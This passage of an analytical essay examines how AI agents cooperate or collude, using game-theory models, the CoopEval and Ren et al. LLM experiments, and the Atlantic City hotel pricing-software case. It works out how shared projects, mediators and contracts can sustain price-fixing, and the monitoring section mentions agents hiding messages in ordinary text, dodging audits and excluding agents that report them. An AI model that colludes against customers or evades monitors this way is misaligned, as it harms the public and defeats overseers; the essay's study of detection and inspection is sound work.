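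*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, so the disagreement does not depend on their sincerity. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The subscribers cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. If courts accept that argument, firms will have less reason to build agents that stop and ask a lawyer before cooperating in a doubtful case.

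A court might not be able to count greater safety in the companies' favour. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raises this problem, citing a Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the rule of reason covers effects on competition and does not allow an argument that competition itself is harmful. An agent that weighed the interests of all outsiders might therefore approve a slowdown that the law forbids.

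Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a special exemption from Congress. Many instead wanted guidance from the competition agencies, including prompt replies when companies ask about a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller makes the related argument that a waiver is unnecessary because existing legal routes already leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

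Others doubt the companies' motives. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal competition agencies, questioned whether they were sincere in asking for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

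How cautious an agent should be in such cases depends on how much useful cooperation is worth. If it were worth 200 points instead of 2, the agent should accept up to a ten-in-eleven chance of a cartel, instead of one in eleven. So people who expect a slowdown to prevent a catastrophe and people who expect it mainly to protect the leading companies could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on everything else.

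A rule could handle the easier cases by letting agents reciprocate over safety information but leaving release dates to each company. Companies can share the results of safety tests or methods for containing dangerous models without promising to delay a product. But if the danger comes from the speed of development, this rule would exclude the cooperation that matters most, agreements to slow down.

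### Threats that carry over from one setting to another

Suppose everyone agrees on which decisions are about prices, and agents obey a rule against basing their prices on a rival's. Two firms that also cooperate on a useful project can still hold a cartel together, because each can threaten to withdraw from the project if the other cuts its price.

Economists have studied this idea in firms that compete in several markets at once. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that meeting in several markets need not help firms collude. If the firms and markets are identical and unit costs are constant, a firm that plans to cheat will cheat in every market at once, so its gain from cheating grows as fast as its punishment. Multimarket contact can help when the threat of punishment in one market is more than enough to prevent cheating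 there, because the firms can use the surplus to support collusion in another.

The dilemma can provide that surplus for the seller game. Suppose the two firms play both games every round, with the dilemma's payoffs multiplied by k, so each firm earns 2k if both cooperate and k if both defect. Both firms charge 6 and cooperate in the dilemma until either one cuts its price or defects. After that, both defect in the dilemma in every round.

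A firm that decides to cheat should charge 4.5 in every round from then on. Its rival may not react and stays at 6, so the cheat gains 4.5 a round for ever, which is worth 4.5/(1 − δ). The cheat should also defect in the dilemma straight away, because its rival is about to withdraw anyway. This brings it 3k instead of 2k, a gain of k. In every later round it gets k instead of 2k, and that stream of losses is worth kδ/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if

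4.5/(1 − δ) + k ≤ kδ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in k gives

k(2δ − 1) ≥ 4.5.

At a δ of 0.9, k must be at least 4.5/0.8, or about 5.6. Defecting in the dilemma gains k now and loses 9k later, which leaves a surplus of 8k to deter undercutting. Undercutting forever is worth 45, so 8k must be at least 45.

The project has to be quite valuable to support the full cartel price. At a k of 5.6, cooperation in the dilemma adds 5.6 a round to each firm's earnings, more than the 4 that each gains from the cartel. Smaller overcharges need much less, because the gain from undercutting, which is the regret calculated earlier, shrinks faster than the overcharge:

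| Price both charge | Gain from undercutting per round | k needed at δ = 0.9 | k needed at δ = 0.99 | Customers' loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 7.75 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 15 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5.63 | 4.59 | 28 |

Even the original dilemma, where k is 1, can support a price of about 4.84 when δ is 0.9. Cooperation in that dilemma adds 2 points a round for the two firms together, while the overcharge it supports costs customers nearly 13.

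The derivation assumes that each firm can see the other's prices and use them to decide what to do in the project. Both games must involve the same two firms and the same δ, and the project must last indefinitely. If the project had other members, withdrawing would hurt them too, as in the public goods game. The firms also need some way to reach a price of 6 and to understand that a price cut will end the project. If one firm told the other this explicitly, the message would be good evidence of an ordinary illegal agreement.

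The least realistic assumption is that the rival keeps its price at 6 forever, because it would be earning 27 a round when it could earn more by competing. If the rule eventually let the rival lower its price, the cheating firm would gain less, and a smaller project would be enough to deter cheating. The threat to end the project is believable, though, because once one firm defects in every round, the other does best by defecting too.

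One way to keep firms from using a shared project to punish price cuts is to have separate agents handle the project and pricing, and to hide the firms' prices from the project agent. That agent could still withdraw if its partner stopped doing its share, but it could not respond to a price cut. The separation would have to cover the notes that agents pass to each other and the managers who supervise both, since a manager who saw a price cut could order the project agent to stop cooperating. Regulators could also require firms to give a reason for leaving a project, but this would miss threats that succeed, because the firm making the threat never has to leave.

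The wording of the pricing restriction also matters. A ban only on prices that react to a rival's would allow two firms to charge 6 in every round, whatever they threaten elsewhere. The regret audit described earlier would catch both firms using only their pricing records, even if nobody knew about the threat or the project.

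## Can contracts, mediators or reputation replace punishment?

Agents could give up retaliation more easily if something else protected them from partners who defect. Businesses that deal with strangers choose their partners, ask about a firm's reputation, hire intermediaries and sign contracts, so they seldom depend on revenge. AI agents can do the same, and mediators and contracts work even when the parties meet only once.

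### Choosing partners and checking their records

An agent that can leave a bad partner doesn't have to stay and trade defections with it. Suppose players in the dilemma earn 1 a round while they look for a new partner. A player who defects gains 1 immediately, but its partner leaves, and it then loses 1 in each round of searching. If the search takes two rounds, defecting leaves it no better off overall when δ is at least 0.62, the same threshold as when both players withdraw for two rounds. If the search takes one round or none, defecting leaves it better off at any δ below 1.

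Leaving also helps against an extortioner. At a δ of 0.9, accepting the 1.33 a round described earlier is worth 13.3 in total, while searching for two rounds and then cooperating with a fair partner is worth 18.1.

Where new partners are easy to find, cooperators need to know who has defected before. Suppose every defection stays on a public record. A new partner checks the record with probability r and defects against anyone it finds there. A known defector then earns 1 from partners who check and 3 from those who don't, or 3 − 2r on average. Defecting does not pay if

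3 + (3 − 2r) × δ/(1 − δ) ≤ 2/(1 − δ), which means r ≥ 1/(2δ).

At a δ of 0.9, it is enough for 56% of partners to check.

A simple list of defections also counts a player who refuses to cooperate with a known defector. To distinguish such refusals from unprovoked defections, the record must show whom each player defected against and what the other player had done before.

Reputation also works only if identities last. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. A developer could change 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and present it as a new one. In the dilemma, a player who takes a new name after each defection earns 3 points every round. A fee of more than 1 point for each new name would make this less profitable than cooperating. Honest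 newcomers would still benefit after the fee, because at a δ of 0.9 lasting cooperation is worth 10 points more to them than mutual defection.

### Mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts change what a player earns by defecting. Promises don't help in a one-off dilemma, because a player who has promised to cooperate still earns 1 more by defecting.

A mediator here is a program that acts for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player's score then depends on the two choices as follows:

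| Player's choice | Other player delegates | Other player defects | Other player cooperates without the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate without the mediator | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns a player less than the alternatives, and it earns more if the other player delegates too. Selfish players can therefore use the mediator without trusting each other. But the mediator protects a lone delegator by withdrawing cooperation on its behalf, so a ban on withdrawal would make the mediator useless.

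A contract can work without any withdrawal. Suppose both players agree in advance that a lone defector will pay the cooperator an amount t. The defector earns 3 − t, compared with 2 for cooperating, so a payment of more than 1 removes the gain from defecting. The cooperator receives t instead of 0, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting as well. Each player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. With a payment of 1.5, both players get 1.5 if one of them defects.

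An agent with such a contract could keep cooperating with a defector and still not be exploited. The payment hurts the defector and compensates the cooperator, whereas added punishment also hurts the punisher. Someone still has to notice the defection and collect the payment, so the job of punishing moves from the agent to an enforcer.

Contracts are especially useful in groups, where members would rather leave costly punishment to one another. In the three-player public goods game from earlier, C gains 5 by contributing nothing. If a contract charges a non-contributor 6 and splits it between the other two, C gets 14 by contributing nothing and 15 by contributing. When C doesn't contribute, A and B get 13 each instead of the 10 they would get without the charge. If the contract takes effect only when all three sign, C gains nothing by refusing, because without a contract nobody contributes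 and everyone gets 10.

### What language models do with these tools

Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in their CoopEval benchmark. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. None of these models is newer than 2025. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. The models played with one another in different combinations and made more than 50,000 decisions.

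Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, the benchmark includes a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. If they differ, the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Each player tries to name a number just below the other's, so two selfish players both end up naming 2.

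In single encounters, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

Under repetition, the models kept the same partners, and there was an 80% chance of another round after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw a record of each new partner's last three rounds. A longer version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done. With mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players then voted on which to use.

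The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% is what they would earn if everyone defected and 100% if everyone cooperated.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 10% | 3% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Repetition with the same partners | 77% | 33% | 89% | 36% | 59% |
| Changing partners, short record | 41% | 17% | 67% | 4% | 32% |
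| Changing partners, longer record | 36% | 10% | 43% | 2% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 81% | 67% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 78% | 71% | 80% |

Contracts had their largest lead in the public goods game. Mediators did worse there, partly because some models proposed poor plans and because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate.

Cooperation fell by about half when partners changed. The models did worse with the longer record, even though it should have helped them distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good reputation did little to help an agent.

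The models also did worse when another round was more likely. With the short record, they achieved 54% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%. A player that weighed the future value of its reputation would have cooperated more at 90%. The weak results may therefore reflect how these models used the records more than any limit on what reputation can do.

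Users would probably abandon models that earn little, which could favour selfish ones. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and letting the higher earners spread over 1,000 steps. In single encounters, the gain from cooperation fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to 99% or more. They did not simulate this for reputation. The simulation also included only existing models, so it can't show whether a developer could train a new one to exploit the others.

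Side payments can leave a careless signer worse off than if it had refused to sign. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point everyone gets when nobody contributes, though its result varied widely between runs. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. A limit on the size of payments would reduce the risk of such losses, and in the dilemma any payment above 1 is enough to support cooperation.

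### Reputation with a choice of partners

Reputation worked much better in an experiment that let agents choose whom to deal with. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some selfish and some prosocial. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip about the partner and decide whether to deal with it again.

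The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Axelrod's tournaments, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments that depended on a partner keeping its word. The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
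| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperators formed close groups and cut their ties with defectors. Gossip added little, perhaps because agents rarely used it to warn others about defectors. In the energy-saving scenario, where Ren and colleagues measured it, about 90% of gossip was positive.

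Partner choice may explain much of the difference between the 93% here and the 41% in CoopEval, but the experiments differ in other ways. Ren and colleagues gave some agents prosocial preferences from the start and had every agent keep track of its own reputation. They did not test reputation without partner choice, so we can't tell from their experiment how much reputation and partner choice each contributed.

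### The same tools in a cartel

CoopEval's results include something close to a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues describe the traveller's dilemma as two sellers setting prices, although the models saw only numbers. In that story, two players who both name 5 have fixed a high price. The players' gains rose from 6% of the maximum to 67% with mediators and 71% with contracts, which counts as success in the benchmark. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use these methods to collude against others.

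In the seller game, undercutting is unprofitable if a contract makes any seller that charges less than 6 pay its rival more than 4.5. A mediator could instead charge 6 for both sellers if both delegate, and 4 for the one that delegates if the other doesn't. A seller that stays out then earns at most 32, compared with 36 if it delegates. Neither arrangement requires patient sellers or repeated rounds, so both can support cartels that withdrawal could not. Courts don't enforce price-fixing contracts, but sellers could leave deposits with a program that makes the payments automatically.

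Public records that let cooperators identify defectors also let sellers notice price cuts and match them. Idowu and colleagues cite a case in which container-shipping companies announced price increases in advance. The European Commission made them stop publishing these non-binding plans but did not fine them.

Partner choice can become a boycott. If sellers share a useful service, the threat of being shut out of it can deter undercutting, much like the threat to end a joint project. Idowu and colleagues also warn that colluding agents may learn to exclude agents that report them.

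Side payments can also break up a cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that guarantees extra revenue to the first seller to abandon a collusive price, but only if the others then cut their prices to punish it. In the seller game, a guarantee of 4 a round would cover everything a seller loses under the grim trigger after cheating, so cheating would be profitable at any δ. If the sellers expect this, they should start competing at once, and no payment would be needed. Even if the guarantee were paid, it would cost 4 a round, while customers would gain 28. But agents might take turns colluding and claiming the reward, and the payer would need to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition.

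### One pricing program for many hotels

Software that recommends prices to several competitors can work much like a mediator. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled in a case about one such program, Rainmaker. Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels had sued the hotels and Rainmaker's provider, Cendyn.

The guests allege that the hotels continuously sent Rainmaker their confidential prices and occupancy figures, and that it used the combined data to recommend prices to each hotel. The hotels could override a recommendation, but Cendyn allegedly reserved overrides for times of need and extreme circumstances, and scored each hotel on how often it used them. According to the complaint, the hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time.

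The complaint also says that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell 8% while their room revenue rose about 22%. The judges found it significant that no hotel responded by cutting its prices. Casino-hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests also spend money gambling.

A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no plausible agreement among the hotels. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed that decision, holding that the allegations, if true, could support a finding that the hotels had conspired to fix prices through the software. The judges said they drew no conclusion about how Rainmaker actually works, and the guests still have to prove their claims.

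The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, had asked the court whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would also be breaking the law. The court answered that the hotels' case involved much more. The guests allege that competitors pooled confidential data and that each was confident the others would not undercut the resulting prices.

The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a case about Cendyn and Las Vegas hotels. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several district courts have also dismissed claims over pricing software. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing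 case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies alleged pooling of confidential data as an important factor in such cases.

A rule against retaliatory pricing would probably not cover the conduct the guests describe, because hotels that nearly always accept the same program's recommendations have little need to punish one another. Existing cartel law is more likely to cover it, because sellers that share a mediator or sign a contract leave evidence of an agreement, while separate agents that collude tacitly may not.

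### What an inspector would need

The main advantage of contracts and mediators is that an inspector can examine them before anyone acts. If a contract fines sellers for charging less than 6, the inspector can calculate that it would gain the sellers 8 a round and cost customers 28, and block it. Finding a disposition to collude inside an agent is much harder. Idowu and colleagues note that a single component of a language model may represent several unrelated ideas. Disabling a component involved in collusion could therefore damage the agent's legitimate work.

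An inspector must know what the actions in a contract mean to tell from its terms whether it would cause harm. CoopEval labeled the actions "A0" and "A1" in its prompts to keep the models from recognizing the games. A contract that pays players for choosing A0 has the same wording whether A0 means sharing data or charging 6.

Commercial pricing software is also much harder to read than a mediator's two-line plan. The lower court in the Atlantic City case wanted the guests to explain how the algorithm helped the hotels exchange information. The Third Circuit replied that this would require them to explain proprietary software before they could obtain evidence about it. The guests can now seek that evidence, but they allege that the overcharging began by June 2018, about eight years before the ruling.

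Idowu and colleagues propose collecting evidence from the start, borrowing methods used against human cartels. The operator would log the messages agents exchange, the actions they take, and what they read from and write to memory. Separate overseer agents, with no stake in the other agents' profits, would look for suspicious patterns. Auditors would investigate these patterns and also check some agents at random, so that agents could not limit their good behavior to times when they expected an audit. The auditors could also replay an interaction without the communication to see whether the agents still coordinated.

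Idowu and colleagues propose that the people who tune agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that outside auditors should review the whole system. They did not test whether their proposals work together.

Even complete logs might not show whether agents are colluding. Agents with similar training can act alike without coordinating, and in new markets nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like. Agents might also learn to avoid suspicious patterns or hide messages in ordinary text. Logs of the agents' actions also don't show what customers lost, so the inspector would still have to estimate the harm to outsiders.

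### Who pays for inspection

Idowu and colleagues list computing costs and privacy among the obstacles to monitoring. Monitoring would probably cost least where a marketplace already runs the mediator or enforces the contracts, because it could keep the logs as part of that work. The marketplace would presumably pass the expense on to its users.

Charging the parties for inspection seems fair, since they gain from the arrangement, but it could discourage small-scale cooperation. Two players in the dilemma gain 2 points a round between them, so a 500-point inspection fee would take a quarter of their gain over 1,000 rounds and all of it over 250. Inspecting a standard contract once and letting many pairs of agents use it would greatly reduce each pair's share of the fee.

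Two sellers planning a cartel could spend up to 8 a round on inspection and still profit, so they would willingly pay for a lenient inspector. The parties should therefore not be allowed to choose who inspects them. Customers have much more at stake, but their losses are spread among many people who take no part in the arrangement. A public authority, funded by fees or taxes, would probably have to act for them. It would also have to keep the logs hidden from rival sellers.
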